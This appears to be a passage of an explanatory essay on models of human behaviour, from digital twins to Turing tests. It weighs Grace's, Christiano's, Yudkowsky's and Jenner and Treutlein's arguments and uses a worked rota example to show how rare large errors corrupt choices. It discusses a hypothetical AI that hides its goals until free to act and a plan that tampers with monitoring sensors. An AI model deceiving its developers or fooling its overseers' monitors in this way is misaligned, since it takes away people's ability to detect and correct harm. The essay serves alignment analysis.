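Zero isn't a realistic baseline either, because random answers would be right 27% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.33. A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, or about 58% before normalisation. The interviews raised raw accuracy by about 11 points, closing roughly half of the gap between the demographic model and the person's own consistency. This gain is real and larger than the one Peng and colleagues found, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 85% figure.

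#### Why 0.85 and 0.20 differ

The main reason is that the two numbers measure different things. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts agreement for everyone is right 90% of the time. But its predictions are the same for every person, so they contribute nothing to a correlation across people. Peng's twins also had a respectable-looking score of 0.748 when measured by closeness to the right answer.

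Park's group also reported high correlations, including 0.78 for personality, but Peng and colleagues explain that these run across questions for each person. Theirs run across people for each question. A small invented example shows the difference, with answers from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree):

| Statement | Maria | Tom | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| My family matters to me | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| I enjoy my job | 5 | 3 | 4 |
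| I like paying taxes | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The twins give identical answers. Across the three statements, those answers correlate above 0.95 with both Maria's and Tom's, because almost everyone values family above taxes. But they don't show whether Maria or Tom agrees more with any single statement. Someone who wants to know which nurse is more likely to accept a shift needs the correlation across people.

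The questions also differed. Many General Social Survey questions concern things that come up in a life story. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews explicitly contain the answer to about one question in ten and give grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng's group used new studies, many with unfamiliar material, for which the earlier answers were a less direct guide.

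It is less likely that interviews are a better source than surveys. The 2024 paper reported an advantage for interviews, but in the revision, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, twins built from interviews and from survey answers were equally accurate on the General Social Survey.

#### What richer data improved

The revision also tested for the distortions that Peng and colleagues had described. Twins built from both the interview and the survey answers gave the same answer as the person they imitated 73% of the time, and the same answer as a model without personal information 64% of the time. Participants matched themselves 80% of the time. These twins were closer to the individual than to a generic answer, the opposite of what Peng's group had found. Their answers had 87% of the human spread, compared with 70% for twins built from demographic facts alone.

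This is good evidence that the distortions are not a fixed property of digital twins, though it comes mostly from one survey. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They state that the data collection and first analyses took place before they founded the company, but the revisions took place afterwards.

Decisions about money were much harder to predict. Participants played five economic games, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The 2024 paper reported a correlation of 0.66 between the twins' choices and people's, but the revision found the twins about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. That simpler method was off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the various twins were off by 0.27 to 0.29, despite the two hours of interview and long survey. The twins' average choices were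 also still closer than people's to those of a player who cares only about earnings.

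## What an undetected imitation implies for relying on a model of humans

Researchers can check a digital twin by asking the real person the same questions. People who rely on a model of humans usually don't have those answers, and may trust the model because nothing in its output looks wrong. Writers on AI alignment disagree about how much to trust such a model. Some see convincing imitations as a sign that AI systems can learn what people want. Others expect the remaining errors to do serious harm once someone acts on the model's predictions.

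### Learned values and generated faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes the hopeful argument in a list of possible gaps in the case that advanced AI threatens human survival. One step in that case is that an AI system whose goals differ only slightly from human ones would still bring about a terrible future. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had supported this step by arguing that human value is fragile. In his example, a system whose goals included everything people care about except avoiding boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment.

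Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn from photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the artificial faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist looked obviously abnormal to her, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller errors.

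She thinks some error is acceptable because people's values already differ. A system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than another person in charge of the future. She considers it plausible that training would bring a system that close, but it could fail if there are too few training examples or if the system develops other goals and pretends to share ours until it is free to act. The goals of such a deceptive system could be almost anything, so her argument applies only if developers avoid building one.

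Grace writes that if she is right, AI systems will mostly care about what developers trained them to care about "as far as we can tell", and people will find it hard to distinguish a system from the person it learned from. This is close to passing a Turing test. Grace presents it as how success might look, but a system that was hiding its goals could also fit the description.

The comparison with faces is also weak because a picture of a face only has to look right, so a viewer can see any error that matters. The text message that wrongly predicted Maria would work on Saturday looked right too, but a stranger could not see the error.

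### Training a machine until a judge can't detect it

The faces on the website come from a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of programs trained in competition. One produces images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from photographs, as an interrogator tries to distinguish a machine from a person. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether developers could make AI systems safe by training their behaviour in a similar way.

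The simplest version, which Christiano describes in *Against mimicry*, is a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its attraction is that it would never do anything the user wouldn't do, so it wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. But this guarantee requires perfect imitation, and Christiano thinks most realistic systems will be unable to match people exactly in any complicated activity, even if they are better than people in many respects.

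An imitator that can't fully match a person may copy the person's failures instead of doing the task. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. The user wants the robot to stack them slowly, even though no human does so. But Christiano points out that by many natural measures the best imitation is a robot that knocks the blocks over every time, because it matches the person in 5% of trials, while a robot that always stacks slowly never does.

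The total variation distance from the person is 0.95 for the robot that always fails and 1 for the robot that always stacks slowly. It is also 0.95 for a robot that fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly otherwise. A developer who cared only about avoiding detection would have no reason to prefer this last robot to the one that always fails, even though it is much more useful. The imitations of social-media users showed a similar conflict, because the replies that were hardest to detect were also further in meaning from what the user had written.

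#### Meeting the machine halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person should do the task in a way the machine can copy. His scheme has three participants. Hugh is a person who always completes the task but tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Arthur is the AI system developers want to train, and its reward depends only on passing as Hugh. Eva, another AI system, learns to tell their work apart. With the blocks, Hugh could learn to take ten seconds, and Arthur could then match him without knocking anything over.

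Arthur can learn a task only if Arthur and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't distinguish. If Hugh could move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the scheme could not teach Arthur to move. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, describes a less obvious difficulty in a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. If Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human, Arthur may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score without them. Christiano proposes that the human inspect what Eva has learned and stop collecting stars.

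Christiano finds the scheme reassuring because nobody rewards Arthur for achieving results in the world. Hugh would also be very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so Eva could identify Arthur if it did. Arthur would therefore learn to avoid catastrophic actions, but only if Eva could recognise them. Most Turing-test interrogators are poor substitutes for Eva. They play only a few games, don't find out whether they were right, and miss differences that a statistical detector can find. A machine can therefore pass their tests without learning to avoid mistakes they wouldn't recognise.

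The scheme also requires Hugh to understand how Eva tells his work from Arthur's, so a person has to be able to follow Eva's reasoning. And if Arthur only learns to do what Hugh can do, it won't surpass him. Christiano answers that Hugh could use other AI systems to produce better work for Arthur to copy. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's wider approach because he can't see any concrete version in which all the parts work together.

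### From ordinary conversation to unusual situations

If a machine produced its words the way people do, a good imitation in ordinary conversation would be a reason to expect a good one elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that language models such as GPT, the family behind ChatGPT, probably don't. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of a text, and predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. For example, a person can easily multiply two large prime numbers, then write down the product followed by the primes. A model that has seen only the product would have to factorise it to predict what comes next, which can be extremely difficult.

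To imitate a person's mistakes, a model has to predict which errors that person will make, even though the person makes them without trying. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included, without being prone to the same errors herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if a model trained to predict text ended up thinking as people do.

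One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that it makes no sense to call predicting text a harder task than being human, because human brains also predict their next sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as demanding. Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering the narrower claim that a model trained to imitate human text could not become more capable than the people who wrote it. The question has changed since then, because developers now also train models in other ways, such as by rewarding answers that people prefer.

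None of this shows that a model's predictions are wrong. An actress who always guessed correctly what a person would do would be a perfectly accurate model of that person, however little she resembled them. In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the character Simplicia is also unconvinced by the actress comparison as an argument against making AI safe through imitation. But if the machine works differently from a person, it may also fail in different situations. Its success in familiar situations is then weaker evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar ones than the same success would be for a human impersonator.

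The experiments give some reason to expect a model's imitation of people to be less convincing in situations less like those in its training data. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, and digital twins reproduced a human bias in a famous experiment but not in a new one.

A long conversation may also lead a model to produce text unlike what it was trained on. Another comment on the post explains an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that one unusual mistake can lead to more, because a language model writes each word as if a person had written all the preceding text, including the parts it wrote itself. In the commenter's example from 2023, ChatGPT analyses a chess game, wrongly claims that a queen has been captured, and continues as if this were true until its moves make no sense. A reader replied that a sufficiently reliable model might drift back towards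 normal text, since it has learned to produce typical text. Fifteen-minute Turing tests can't settle which of these would happen to a model of a human run for weeks.

### Typical errors and the worst error

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose a system estimates how good each possible outcome is, and no estimate is wrong by more than ε. If it chooses the outcome with the highest estimate, that outcome can be at most 2ε worse than the best one available. At worst, the system has overrated its choice by ε and underrated the best outcome by ε.

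They are more worried about a system that is nearly perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in a few others. Their example is a plan that tampers with the sensors people use for monitoring, so that everything appears fine when it isn't. A system trained on human feedback might judge most ordinary situations correctly but rate this plan highly. Its typical error would be tiny, but no small ε would bound its error in every case.

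A Turing test can easily miss such errors, as with the model that approved a dangerous dose in one conversation in a thousand. Grace happened to see a rare failure, the face made of green goo. She guesses that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared about it. How rare they would have to be depends on how people use the model.

### Choosing plans by predicted approval

Suppose a model of humans predicts how much the nurses on a ward would approve of a proposed rota, and it badly overrates one rota in a thousand. If a manager uses it to check a rota they have already drawn up, the chance of being misled in this way is only 0.1%. The chance is higher if the manager has the model rate thousands of rotas and adopts the one with the highest rating, because overrating a rota makes it more likely to be chosen.

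#### When the errors are small

Suppose there are 10,000 possible rotas. The nurses' true approval of them follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction equals the true approval plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of the predictions is then

√(1² + 0.3²) = 1.044.

The highest of 10,000 values from a standard normal distribution is about 3.85 on average, so the top-rated rota has a predicted approval of about 3.85 × 1.044 = 4.0. Some of this is prediction error, because a rota is more likely to come first if its predicted approval is too high. True approval accounts for 1/1.09 of the variance in the predictions, so the top-rated rota's true approval is about 4.0/1.09 = 3.7.

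The nurses' favourite among all 10,000 rotas would have an approval of 3.85 on average. The model's errors therefore lowered the approval of the manager's chosen rota by only about 0.16, even though the manager chose the most extreme prediction out of 10,000. This supports Grace's view that a model can be slightly wrong about what people want and still lead to good choices.

#### When a few errors are large

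Suppose the model has a rare fault. If a rota books the same nurse on two wards at once, the model counts her as two people and rates the rota 10 points too high. Ten of the 10,000 rotas contain such a double booking, and the nurses' true approval of these follows the same distribution as for the others. The faulty rotas have ratings of around 10, while the best of the rest has a rating of about 4, so the highest-rated rota will almost always be a faulty one.

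The winner's true approval is now only about 1.5. The winner in effect comes from just ten rotas, since the other 9,990 have no chance. The manager would have done equally well by considering ten rotas with a model that didn't have the fault.

Yet the fault hardly affects the model's overall accuracy. It raises the average prediction by 0.01 and lowers the correlation between predicted and true approval from 0.96 to 0.92. If the manager checks the predictions for 100 randomly chosen rotas against the nurses' answers, there is a 90% chance that the sample will include none of the ten faulty rotas. The manager would have to check about 2,600 rotas to have a 95% chance of including at least one. This supports Jenner and Treutlein's view that a model can be right in almost every case and still be unsafe to use for choosing.

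The fault can make a wider search produce a worse result. Suppose each rota has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing the double booking. A search through 100 rotas will include a faulty one about 10% of the time, and the winning rota's true approval will average 2.2. A search through 1,000 will include one 63% of the time, and the average will fall to 1.3. Without the fault, the wider search would have raised the average from 2.4 to 3.1.

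#### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the faulty rotas are as good as the others on average. The manager's choice is therefore disappointing but still better than about 93% of all the rotas. The outcome is worse in Jenner and Treutlein's sensor example, because the tampering that makes the plan look good also hides the harm. If the double-booked rotas left wards so short of staff that the rotas' true approval was −5, but the model rated them at about 5, they would still be rated above all the others, and the manager would adopt one of the worst rotas on the list.

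The fault also has to be large, because if the model overrated the ten rotas by only 2 points, an ordinary rota would usually win. But the assumed accuracy is very generous. If predictions correlated with true approval at only 0.20, as the digital twins' answers did with people's, the winner's true approval would be about 0.8 even without a rare fault.

Random checks are also a poor way to find this kind of fault. The manager could find it by inspecting the top-rated rota and noticing that it books someone twice. Another precaution is to choose at random from the 10% of rotas with the highest ratings, a method that alignment researchers call *quantilisation*. This gives only a 1% chance of choosing a faulty rota, and the average true approval is about 1.7, slightly better than always choosing the top-rated rota.

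#### How hard people will search

The generator behind the faces on Grace's website produces typical examples of faces and doesn't search for the image with the highest score. Jenner and Treutlein point out that such a search gives a very different result, because the image that a face detector rates as most face-like isn't a face. Producing typical examples isn't enough for tasks that require better-than-human performance, since there are no examples of it to learn from.

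Whether this undermines Grace's argument depends on how hard AI systems search for highly rated plans. Grace doubts that most of them will search relentlessly. She imagines a system that tidies a house by following very many simple rules, without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. She adds that if systems that search harder tend to produce destructive results, people will have a reason not to build them.

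Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly build systems that lead to bad outcomes, but expect people to want help with increasingly difficult goals. Some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are already hard. Others become harder through competition, because a campaign that uses AI to win an election may face an opponent who is doing the same. To achieve something unprecedented, a system must find a new plan. The human model then has to predict people's reactions to situations unlike any in its training data, and ordinary conversation provides the least evidence about its accuracy in those situations.

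More accurate predictions would not fully solve the problem. Jenner and Treutlein argue that searching for the plan people would most approve of would be unsafe even if a system could predict their answers perfectly. People can approve of a plan because they don't understand what it will do. If the nurses also overlooked the double bookings, they might be delighted with a rota that seemed to give everyone more time off, and the model's high rating would accurately predict their approval. Neither a Turing test nor a comparison with the nurses' own answers could reveal the fault, because the nurses' answers would contain the same mistake as the model's.
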